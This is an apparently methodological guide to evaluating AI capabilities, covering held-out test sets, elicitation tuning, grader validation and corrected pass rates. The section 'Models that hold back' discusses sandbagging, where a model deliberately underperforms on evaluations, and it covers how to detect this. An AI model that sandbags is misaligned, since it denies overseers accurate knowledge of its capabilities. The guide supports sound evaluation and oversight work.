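Unlike hydrologists, who can check a prediction against the measured flow, evaluators can't measure a model's capability directly. A low score on cryptography may mean that the model is weak there or only that a prompt tuned on web security doesn't suit it. Running an untuned prompt on the same tasks helps to distinguish the two. If the tuned prompt beats the untuned one by about as much as it did on web security, the tuning has probably carried over.

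Klemeš called the power of his tests "rather modest" and regarded complete success in them as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. The past may also contain nothing like the conditions that matter, and for such cases *A framework for testing the ability of models to project climate change* (2014) recommends differential tests with the best available proxy data. For an evaluator worried about projects that take months, that would mean testing on the longest tasks anyone can obtain and stating how much shorter they are than those projects.

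Harder tests don't always distinguish better between models. *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* applied the scheme to three models in Zimbabwe. According to Nicolle and colleagues, the ordinary and differential tests gave broadly similar results in that study, but a later study of four other models found the differential test better at telling them apart.

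### When there are too few tasks to divide

A team with only 60 tasks in 15 families has too few to set most of them aside, but it can use cross-validation. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) explains that the developer repeatedly splits the data into different fitting and checking parts, then averages the errors from the checks. This works well for judging one method. But if a team compares ten prompts this way and reports the winner's average error, that figure tends to be too low, because the winning prompt was probably helped by luck on those checks.

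Nested cross-validation deals with this by repeating the choice of prompt in every round:

1. Set aside three of the fifteen families.
2. Choose the best of the ten prompts using only the other twelve.
3. Run the chosen prompt on the three families and record the results.
4. Start again with a different three, until every family has had its turn.

If the list of prompts is fixed, the second step is to pick the one with the highest score. If a program rewrites the prompts after seeing failures, that step needs its own rotation of families, so one cross-validation runs inside another.

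The average over the five rounds estimates how well a prompt chosen this way performs on new families. It isn't the score of any particular prompt, since different rounds may choose different ones. The team then makes its final choice using all fifteen families. Because that choice uses more data, the earlier average will tend to be slightly too low, which is dangerous for a rule-out claim because the team could rule out a capability the model has.

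Each round also has to start afresh, and an engineer who has read all 60 tasks can't forget them, so the method suits automatic tuning much better than tuning by hand. The method doesn't create any new tasks either. With the same correlation within families, 60 tasks give about as much information as 32 independent ones, far short of the 83 in the running example. The rounds also share much of their tuning data, so the spread of their results is a poor guide to the uncertainty. Leaving out one family at a time is the extreme version, and evaluators can also use it to see how far an estimated time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, depends on a single family.

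### Who holds the test set

The split protects the result only if the people tuning the set-up can't see the test tasks. Brown and colleagues, writing for the US Department of Defense, want a separate evaluator to hold the test data and verify the developer's results. Developers may assess their own models too, but they have a strong incentive to meet whatever criteria the evaluator sets.

In the running example, a custodian outside the tuning team would keep the 160 tasks, their answers and the grading rules. The team would give the custodian its finished prompt and scaffold. Before touching the test set, the custodian should run a few development tasks to check that the tools work in the new environment, because a fault found halfway through the test could force a second run. The answers and grading scripts should stay on a machine the tested model cannot reach, since a model with file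 access might find them.

The custodian should also keep an access log that records who opened which tasks, which version of the set-up ran on them, and what results went back to whom. Evaluators need the log to count how many times results from the test set could have influenced someone's choices, so that they can correct for repeated use. The log can't prove, however, that nobody copied a task.

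Encryption keeps stored tasks away from web crawlers and casual readers, but someone has to decrypt them to run the test. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every task. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) describe a language test from the company RWS that has ranked 53 models on a public leaderboard while keeping its questions private. They mention earlier proposals that developers guarantee not to train on test data. Such a guarantee would address the problem, but the evaluator would usually have to trust the developer to keep it.

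Some organisations therefore divide their tasks into several tiers. Anyone can read the public tasks. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but evaluators send them to companies' servers when testing those companies' models. The private tasks never leave machines that the evaluators control. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI, uses these tiers, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* credits the original ARC benchmark with introducing the split between public and private tasks. To use the private tier, evaluators need a copy of the model, which the developers of leading closed models rarely provide, so semi-private testing is often the most secure option for those models.

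An outside evaluator can still depend on the developer for money or access. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that third-party evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independence, covering access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside.

### NIST's tests on blind data

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that offers this kind of custody to anyone who accepts its rules. AITE tests models on data that NIST does not release. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party between two groups of volunteers. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how top models perform on it. Model providers submit models and see how they compare with others on the same data.

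NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three initial tests, all combining images and text. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on checking variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety events.

The programme is still small. It launched with results from a single model, listed only as "Example Model 1", and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tasks and intends to publish scores with measures of uncertainty. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. It also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

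These first tests measure useful skills, so they can't support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous one. The same arrangement could support that claim if the tasks measured dangerous skills. For example, an organisation with sensitive biology tasks could have a custodian test many models on them without giving the tasks to the teams that tune those models.

### What secrecy costs

When a test set is secret, outsiders can't find its faulty tasks. Suppose 16 of the 160 test tasks are impossible because a file is missing or the answer key is wrong. A model that succeeds on 20% of the sound tasks will then score 18% on average, and its chance of scoring below the 12.8% pass line rises from 5% to about 10%.

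*M-GATE* shows how hard this can be to judge from outside. In part of the test, models judge whether sentences in 30 languages are grammatical. The best model's verdicts correlated at only 0.36 with the linguists', where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Linguists cross-checked the sentences, but Burkert and colleagues accept that some judgements in Quechua and Guarani may be open to dispute. They have published only sample sentences that are not in the live test, so outside speakers of those languages can't tell how many of the models' apparent errors are disagreements about usage.

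Evaluators can reduce the problem by having experts solve every task before the set is sealed, and by letting an outside reviewer inspect it in confidence. They can also publish the development set so that outsiders can look for faults in it. Because the team in the running example drew its task families at random, faults should be about equally common in the development and test sets. If outsiders find eight faulty tasks among the 80 in the development set, the team should expect around 16 among the 160 in the test set and look for them before the test.

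A private test can also drift away from what its public version measured. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a Stanford-led paper, simulates a market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of users. For each benchmark, it compares the published score with the satisfaction of the users whose needs the benchmark matched most closely. When language models made the developers' decisions, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between the two on ten benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

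In the simulation, the private questions weight abilities slightly differently from the public ones. In a simplified case, a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. A public medical benchmark that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% would give it 0.57. A private version that weights them equally would give it 0.60, although the model is no more useful to a doctor. If the public score already overstated the model's usefulness, the private score overstates it more. When the researchers hid the questions but kept the weights the same, the gap between score and usefulness no longer widened consistently, so the change in weights caused the widening, not secrecy alone.

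The researchers present this stylized simulation as a source of hypotheses. They chose the benchmarks' weights themselves and calculated satisfaction with a formula. Counting only users who care most about safety would reverse the result on four of the 13 benchmarks. They also left out the internal capability tests that developers use when deciding whether to release a model, so their counts provide little evidence about rule-out claims.

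The mechanism is still plausible enough to guard against. The team with 240 tasks drew both sets at random from one pool, so the mix of abilities they test can differ only by chance. The team would lose that protection if it wrote the private tasks separately or saved the hardest ones for the sealed set.

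## Tuning prompts, tools and agents on development tasks only

With 160 tasks sealed, the team has 80 left to work on. It can read them, rerun them and adjust anything in response, including the prompts, the scaffold, the computing budget and, if the developer allows further training, the model. The team then freezes the set-up, and the custodian runs the test set once. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls tuning on the data used for final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

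NAAIMES suggests exploring two to five tasks by hand and, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. It says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than these percentages. With 240 tasks, a 25% share would leave only 60 test tasks, far fewer than the error thresholds require, so it is safer to size the test set first and tune on the rest.

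### From the first run to the frozen set-up

The team might begin with a single family of four tasks and read everything the model did. It also needs a baseline, such as the score with a plain prompt and basic tools, to tell how much the tuning helped. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises a checklist for AISI's own researchers. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They fix glaring failures, try all the prompting techniques that might help, and report what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it.

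METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published guidelines for sorting a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Type of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to ability, and one fix works everywhere | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
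| Trade-off: easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may hurt others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Improve the set-up, or decide to patch such failures wherever they occur | Patch only if the team decided to do so during development |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Make a good-faith attempt | Normally leave as a failure |

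Under METR's stopping rule, tuning ends once the team has fixed all spurious failures and has either dealt with every major failure type or dealt with the top five and seen new ones emerge. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

Before tuning starts, the team should write down its rule for when to stop. A developer hoping for a low score has a reason to stop early, so the rule should not let the team stop because the development score is well below the 20% cut-off. Stopping early because the score is far above 20% does no harm if the team then treats the model as above the cut-off.

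Freezing means recording everything that could change the score: the model version and its provider, the prompts, the scaffold's code, the tools, the token budget (how many words or parts of words the model can process), the sampling settings and the grader. The team also has to freeze its rules for handling failures, because METR's guidelines allow corrections during the test. Suppose the model solves 15 of the 160 test tasks, and another nine runs fail because of refusals or a crashing tool. The limit is 20, so 15 successes would clear the model, but counting all nine failures as successes would bring the total to 24 and the model would not be cleared. If the frozen rules call for fixing the tool and rerunning the affected tasks, the custodian can do that and report the scores before and after. Without such rules, the team would decide how to count the failures already knowing how each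 choice affects the verdict.

### Why weak elicitation is the dangerous error

Tuning on the test tasks tends to overstate what the model can do. Stopping the tuning too soon understates it, which is the dangerous error when the evaluation is meant to rule out a capability.

Suppose a model could succeed on 24% of tasks with a good scaffold, but succeeds on only 12% with the team's scaffold. It then has about a 59% chance of scoring below the pass line, although the team designed the test to limit false reassurance to 5%. That limit covers chance variation in which tasks the team drew, and holds only if the scaffold brings out the ability being tested. Adding tasks makes the problem worse, because with ten times as many, the pass line would rise to nearly 18% and the model would score below it almost every time.

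### How much the set-up changes the score

AISI says research has found that elicitation can produce gains comparable to using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. But the effect varies greatly between tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger token budgets than published tests typically allow. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget or, where that is a range, over its upper end.

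| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Tested budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

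The team's pass line is about seven points below the cut-off to allow for chance, and a gap of 11.7 points would exceed that allowance. The 11.7 figure is uncertain, since it comes from only 12 FrontierMath problems and has a margin of ±11.0.

The hacking results are more worrying for a rule-out claim, because all ten models tested were still improving on the 71 challenges as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off sooner than the newer ones, which generally kept gaining. A token budget copied from last year's evaluation may therefore understate the capability of this year's model by more than it did for its predecessor.

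Repeated submissions raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, when an attempt counted as a success if any answer in it was right. These scores measure something different from first-answer accuracy, which is what the team's 20% cut-off applies to. Whether extra answers should count depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again, but someone following laboratory instructions may not learn for weeks that a step was wrong. If the team allows resubmission, it also has to reconsider the cut-off.

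*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) shows that a tight token budget can hide a model's capability. One model passed 1 of 48 runs on a narrow type of construction task with a budget of 115,000 output tokens, which it used up before writing anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62. Evaluators who treated the first 48 runs as independent tasks would have calculated a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% on the pass rate and cleared a model that succeeds about half the time with twice the budget.

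A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial coding tools, each built for its own company's models. To check whether the differences could be luck, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of them, so neither had a clear advantage, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result. METR suggests that these tools may gain little in its tests because people normally use them interactively, checking the agent's work as it goes.

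*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar split within computer security. Success on Cybench, an offensive benchmark, rose with spending, but more expensive runs did not reliably do better on a defensive benchmark. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, cites an Anthropic finding that even relabelling multiple-choice options from (A) to (1) can shift accuracy by about five points. A team therefore can't take the right allowance for elicitation from another paper and has to work it out by varying the set-up on its own development tasks.

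### Is overfitting harmless in safety work?

If understating ability is the dangerous error, safety evaluators have some reason to worry less about overfitting, though not to ignore it. A set-up tuned on the test tasks gives too high a score, which errs on the side of caution. If a team tuned freely on all 240 tasks, tried every technique it knew and still got only 3%, the low score would be strong evidence that the model can't do those tasks.

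But overfitting also causes false alarms. Suppose a model's success rate is 10% on new tasks and 16% on tasks the team has tuned on. If the model is tested on the tuned tasks, its chance of passing falls from the planned 80% to about 21%.

Tuning on the test tasks can also cause false reassurance when evaluators compare models. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments in which a developer treats a new model as acceptable because it scores below an older model already judged safe. Suppose the older model scored 15% after weeks of tuning on the test tasks but would score only 9% on new ones. A new model that scores 13% with little tuning would look weaker, although it is more capable.

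Most seriously, overfitting can hide how much of a model's ability remains undiscovered. If a team keeps adding hints about particular tasks, its score will rise and then level off, and the team may conclude that it has found everything the model can do. But those hints don't help on new tasks, where a better planning tool or a larger budget might have doubled the success rate. The final score therefore overstates how well the team's set-up works on new tasks and may understate how well an attacker's set-up would work, and nobody knows which error is larger.

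METR treats a development score far above the test score as a possible sign of overfitting, and suggests also testing an agent less closely fitted to the development tasks. If that agent does better on the test, the tuning has reduced performance on new tasks. Under a run-once rule, the team has to plan this second run in advance and say which score will decide the verdict, and the higher score is the safer choice.

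### Judging whether the tuning went far enough

The easiest evidence to collect is a curve of development score against effort, measured in tokens, working days or techniques tried. For token budgets, *Beyond Success Rate* recommends applying the lower budget to completed runs and counting any success that needed more than that budget as a failure. Both budgets then apply to the same attempts, so random variation between runs can't cause the difference in score. The method is less reliable if the agent knows its budget and would have worked differently with a smaller one.

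With only 80 tasks, the curve is noisy. If a new tool wins four tasks and loses one, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 19% of the time. A curve that looks flat could still be rising by a few points with each change.

Even a truly flat curve may show only that one approach has stopped improving. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined AI agents that tried to improve other models through further training. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the trained model gained 51.8 points during the first half of the agent's token budget and 9.8 during the second. On AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics test, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem, which is within the noise. The paper attributes this to the agents using the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy. People do this too, so a team should try at least one quite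 different approach, such as a new scaffold or fine-tuning instead of more prompt writing, before accepting a flat curve as a reason to stop.

A second team is a better check on whether elicitation was adequate. An example protocol from METR (2024) treats elicitation as adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the test score. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and ideally to have another team try. Evaluators don't have to rule out that someone trying a hundred strategies would get lucky with one.

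In the running example, the second team would get the same model, the 80 development tasks and a fixed period, but not the first team's prompts. The second team should finish before the test, so that any improvement can go into the frozen set-up. The overlap between the teams' discoveries also gives an estimate of how many useful techniques exist. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by catching and marking some animals, then checking what share of a second catch is already marked. If each team finds six useful techniques and three are the same, the estimate is 6 × 6 / 3 = 12 techniques, of which the teams have found nine. The true total is probably higher, because teams that read the same papers will find and miss the same techniques.

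As a last check, evaluators who keep access to older models can rerun them with newer elicitation methods and see how far the original scores fell short. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation methods, notes that people have repeatedly drawn unsuspected abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Evaluators should use fresh tasks for the reruns, as METR did when it measured the gains from its own elicitation. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* says the aim was to avoid tasks that had already influenced the scaffold.

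The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for later techniques, giving results a limited period of validity, or both. Leaving room makes a claim harder to support. If past models eventually reached 1.5 times their original success rates, a team claiming "below 20%" would need to show that the current success rate is below 13.3%. On 160 tasks, the pass line would drop to about 7.2%, and a model with a 10% success rate would pass only one time in five. The team therefore has to choose how much room to leave before it decides how many tasks to write. An expiry date requires less at first, but it can't help if the developer has published the weights, because the model can no longer be withdrawn.

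The elicitation effort needed also depends on who might misuse the model. The Forum suggests matching elicitation to what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources, and testing versions of the model with reduced safety restrictions, because jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning can remove refusals. Results from a scaffold that takes experts six months to build may be of little use in judging the risk from a lone amateur, but they matter a great deal in judging the risk from a government.

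### Models that hold back

All of this assumes that the model is trying, but a model might deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations, and says METR has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch this.

Separating development from test tasks gives no protection against a model that deliberately underperforms. If a model could solve 30% of the tasks but holds itself to 10% throughout, it will score about 10% on both sets. The close agreement would normally reassure the team that it had not overfitted, but it doesn't show whether the model held back. The confidence bound doesn't cover this possibility either, since it describes only how the model behaves when tested.

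Evaluators need other evidence, which they can look for in transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that such analysis has helped guard against problems that would undermine claims about capability. A model that abandons an easy task with most of its budget left deserves a closer look, though it may just have made a mistake. METR also argues that active elicitation, including fine-tuning, makes it harder to cheat an evaluation by tweaking a model to fail the particular tasks in it.

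Evaluators can also test their elicitation methods on a model known to be hiding an ability. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to conceal an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. METR suggests putting a password-locked model through the whole evaluation and checking that the lock doesn't change the final score. If the score changes, the team knows its elicitation can miss hidden abilities. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because an ability that researchers hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one a model conceals in its own way.

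## Checking automated graders against separate human labels

A script can check whether a program passes its tests, but many tasks end in a written plan or explanation, which is slow and expensive for people to mark. Evaluators therefore often ask a second language model to grade the attempts. Suppose this grader passes 24 of the 160 test attempts, or 15%. The team can clear the model being tested only if no more than 20 attempts pass, so the raw count is too high. But some of those 24 attempts may be failures, and the grader may have missed some successes.

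### Tuning on one set of labels and testing on another

Evaluators tune a grader to match human labels, much as they tune a prompt on development tasks. They reword the grader's instructions and its rubric (the list of things a successful attempt must contain), and if the grader gives scores, they also choose the pass mark.

The team therefore needs two sets of labelled attempts, from different task families. It tunes the grader on the first set and freezes it. People then label the second set without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the team estimates two rates:

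- Se (sensitivity), the share of real successes that the grader passes;
- Sp (specificity), the share of real failures that the grader fails.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports that grading systems rarely keep calibration labels separate from validation labels. Labels used to pick the best of several graders also can't serve as an independent check on the chosen grader. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, recommend that evaluators pick the grader on a separate set of labels or else apply a stricter test.

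A single agreement figure can't replace the two rates. If the true success rate is 10%, a grader with Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.93 is right about 92% of the time, but a grader that marks every attempt as a failure is right 90% of the time. Even when agreement is high, comparing models on raw verdicts isn't necessarily safe. In simulations with numeric scores, Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement, the risk of a spurious difference was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect".

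### Correcting the pass rate

The grader's passes are a mixture of real successes it recognised and failures it let through. If *p* is the true success rate, the expected pass rate is

*q* = *p* × Se + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

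The correction is itself fitted to the second set of labels, so its uncertainty has to include theirs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of test attempts, *m*₀ the number of labelled failures and *m*₁ the number of labelled successes. The team uses its effective sample size of 84 for *n*.

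| | Rates from the tuning labels | Rates from fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| Se | 0.95 | 0.85, from 100 successes |
| Sp | 0.98 | 0.93, from 200 failures |
| Corrected success rate | 14.0% | 10.3% |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 20.9%, ignoring label error | 19.2%, including label error |
| Supports "below 20%"? | No | Yes |

The fresh labels change the conclusion, perhaps in a surprising direction, since they show that the grader is less accurate and the model less capable than first estimated. Most attempts fail, so even a 7% chance of passing a failure produces many false passes. At a true success rate of 10.3%, the grader would pass about 14 real successes and 10 failures, which accounts for the 24 passes.

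The error can also easily make the estimate too low. If the fresh labels had shown that the grader recognised only 60% of successes, with Sp still at 0.98, the corrected rate would have been 22.4%, and the rates from the tuning labels would have made the model look much less capable than it is.

### How firm the new verdict is

The margin is very thin. The simple formula behind the 19.2% tends to give slightly low upper bounds when successes are rare. Lee and colleagues recommend a version that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which raises the bound to about 20.4%. The test that Feng and colleagues propose calculates the spread for a model exactly at the cut-off, as the team did when it set its original pass line. With this grader, the highest pass rate allowed would be 14.6%, or 23 attempts, and 24 of the model's attempts passed.

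All three calculations are defensible, so the team has to choose one before the test. If it chose the simple formula, it can claim "below 20%", but it should say that the other two would not have supported that claim. A team planning from scratch would do better to choose one of the stricter calculations.

The 300 labels may also provide less information than 300 independent labels would. If many of them come from repeated attempts at the same tasks, the grader will tend to repeat its mistakes. Halving the effective number of labels raises the simple bound to 19.8%.

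Labels on failures matter more here than labels on successes, because at a true rate of about 10%, an error of one point in Sp shifts the corrected rate nearly nine times as far as an error of one point in Se. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten attempts of each kind first, then using the grader's apparent error rates to divide the remaining labels. For the running example, their rule gives roughly 240 failures and 60 successes. But this split lowers the bound only from 19.2% to 19.1%, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few test tasks.

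People who can label 300 attempts to check a grader could instead grade the 160 test attempts themselves. If they found 16 successes, the upper bound would be about 15.4%, much lower than the bound from the grader. Lee and colleagues compare these two uses of a fixed labelling budget, assuming that the grader can mark unlimited further attempts for free. By their formula, a grader equally good at recognising successes and failures must be right about 85% of the time to beat direct human grading at even the most favourable success rate, and about 93% of the time when the true rate is 10%. None of the seven graders they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

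For a single test of 160 tasks, people should usually do the grading. An automated grader makes more sense if the team will test many models or run each task dozens of times, provided its error rates stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the grader's pass rate without estimating Se and Sp. People label a random sample of the tested model's attempts, and evaluators subtract the grader's average error in that sample from its pass rate on the unlabelled attempts. If the grader passes 15% of the unlabelled attempts, and in a sample of 200 it passes 30 where people pass 21, it overstates the sample's pass rate by 4.5 points and the corrected estimate is 10.5%. A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts the grader's weight, so that the estimate relies mainly on the human labels when the grader is poor.

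This usually gives narrower intervals than Rogan-Gladen, which divides by Se + Sp − 1. When that number is small, every error in the rates grows. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena. They treated a random 10% of the votes as known and tried to recover the overall win rate, repeating this 1,000 times. The average widths of the 90% intervals were:

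| Method | Width (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27–30 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 35–44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76–96 |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless, but the uncorrected verdicts were worse because in several cases their intervals never contained the true win rate.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled attempts to succeed about as often as the unlabelled ones. The team's fresh labels don't meet this requirement because the team deliberately collected 100 successes and 200 failures. In that set the grader passes 99 attempts and people pass 100, so the grader's average error is almost zero and the "corrected" rate is 15.3%. Rogan-Gladen gives 10.3% because it uses the grader's error rates on successes and failures separately. Lee and colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations where the success rate was 50% in the test data and ranged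 from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, while the basic prediction-powered estimate did not.

The choice between the two therefore depends on how the labels were collected. It also matters whether the labellers chose attempts based on earlier results, for example by seeking out cases like those the grader had just got wrong. Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a sampling plan that ignores earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although some newer ones allow adaptive sampling. However they sample, evaluators need a reasonable number of labels. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result from fewer than 15.

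### Choosing a pass mark with a guaranteed error rate

If a grader scores each attempt from 0 to 1, evaluators have to decide the lowest score that counts as a success. For a rule-out claim, the worrying mistake is marking a real success as a failure, so evaluators might require that at most 2% of the attempts marked as failures are really successes. If the grader then passed 15% of attempts, the true success rate could be at most 15% plus 2% of the other 85%, or 16.7%, before allowing for chance in the choice of tasks.

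A method called Learn Then Test can find such a pass mark:

1. Before looking at the labels, list the candidate pass marks from lowest to highest. The lowest is the most cautious because it marks the fewest attempts as failures.
2. For the first candidate, count the labelled attempts that score below it and the real successes among them.
3. Calculate the chance of seeing so few successes if their true share were exactly 2%. If the chance is at most 5%, accept the candidate and try the next one.
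4. Stop at the first candidate that fails this test, and use the highest one accepted.

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested the method on models that score inputs for decisions such as blocking a harmful prompt or discarding an irrelevant document. They used 47 model-dataset combinations and six error limits from 5% to 50%, and set the method to be wrong at most 10% of the time. They also tried two shortcuts. One treats the score as a probability and sets the threshold equal to the error limit. The other picks a threshold whose observed error on the labelled data is within the limit.

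| Method | Settings with a measurable result | Share over the limit on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% |
| Score treated as a probability | 250 | 42.0% |
| Observed error within the limit | 209 | 51.7% |

The last shortcut does worst because it selects thresholds that performed well on the labelled data by chance. Learn Then Test avoids this partly by returning no threshold when it finds none acceptable, which happened in 129 of the 282 settings. At the 5% limit, it found an acceptable threshold in only 10 of 47 settings.

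Strict limits also require many labels. To certify the 2% limit with 95% confidence, evaluators need at least 149 labelled attempts below the pass mark, with no real successes among them. These must be a random sample from the population of attempts the grader will be used on, because the share of real successes below the pass mark depends on how common successes are overall. With Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.93, about 7.5% of the attempts marked as failures in the team's fresh set are real successes, but if the true success rate were 10.3%, the figure would be 1.8%.

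### When people disagree about the labels

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or settle disagreements by a fixed procedure, and Feng and colleagues leave disagreement as an open problem. On difficult tasks, disagreement between people can change the conclusion. In the team's fresh labels, the grader passed 14 of the 200 attempts that people called failures. If experts reviewed those 14 and decided that six were real successes, the corrected rate would rise to 13.3% and the upper bound to about 21.6%, so changing six labels out of 300 would reverse the conclusion.

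Two people should therefore label each attempt independently, and a third should settle disagreements without knowing the grader's verdict. Reviewing only the cases where the grader and the labellers differ finds the human mistakes that count against the grader but misses those the grader shares. The labelling rules also need to cover unusual cases, such as attempts that reach the right answer by cheating. If experts still disagree after discussion, the team can calculate the bound with the disputed attempts counted each way, and make the claim only if both bounds are below 20%.

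### When the grader's error rates change

Rogan-Gladen also assumes that Se and Sp are the same for the test attempts as for the labelled ones. A new task family or a new model can break this assumption. Suppose the team measured its rates on an older model that wrote convincing wrong answers, so the grader passed 7% of that model's failures. If the new model's failures are more obvious and the grader passes only 3% of them, a 15% pass rate means a true rate of 14.6%, but the team would report 10.3%.

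Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with Mistral Large as one of the graders. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction using the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Se + Sp − 1, which is 0 for a grader that does no better than guessing, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but greatly overstated its lead, at 14.9 points.

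Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each model, and the difference between models, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using the same error rates for both models, but a small one doesn't prove that doing so is safe. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet correcting both models with the same rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were nearly level. If the grader is this poor, he advises weakening the claim, and warns against choosing the correction that gives the most favourable answer.

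The best protection is to label some of the actual test attempts. In the running example, the custodian could have people outside the tuning team review all 24 passes and a random 40 of the 136 attempts the grader failed. If they confirmed 14 of the passes and found one missed success among the 40, the estimate would be 14 + 136/40, or about 17 successes in 160. This takes only 64 labels and doesn't assume that the grader behaves the same way on other tasks or other models. But finding one missed success in 40 leaves the total number of missed successes very uncertain, so the team may prefer to have people check all 136.

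## Fitting capability scales and forecasts, then testing them on new data

A success rate describes one model on one set of tasks. It can't be fairly compared with another model's rate on easier tasks, and it isn't enough to predict how the next model will do. To make these comparisons and predictions, evaluators fit a scale to many models' results, and sometimes fit a trend to the scores on that scale. Both the scale and the trend need testing on data that wasn't used to fit them.

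### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times skilled people took to complete it, or an expert's estimate where no usable times exist. The probability that a model completes the task is then

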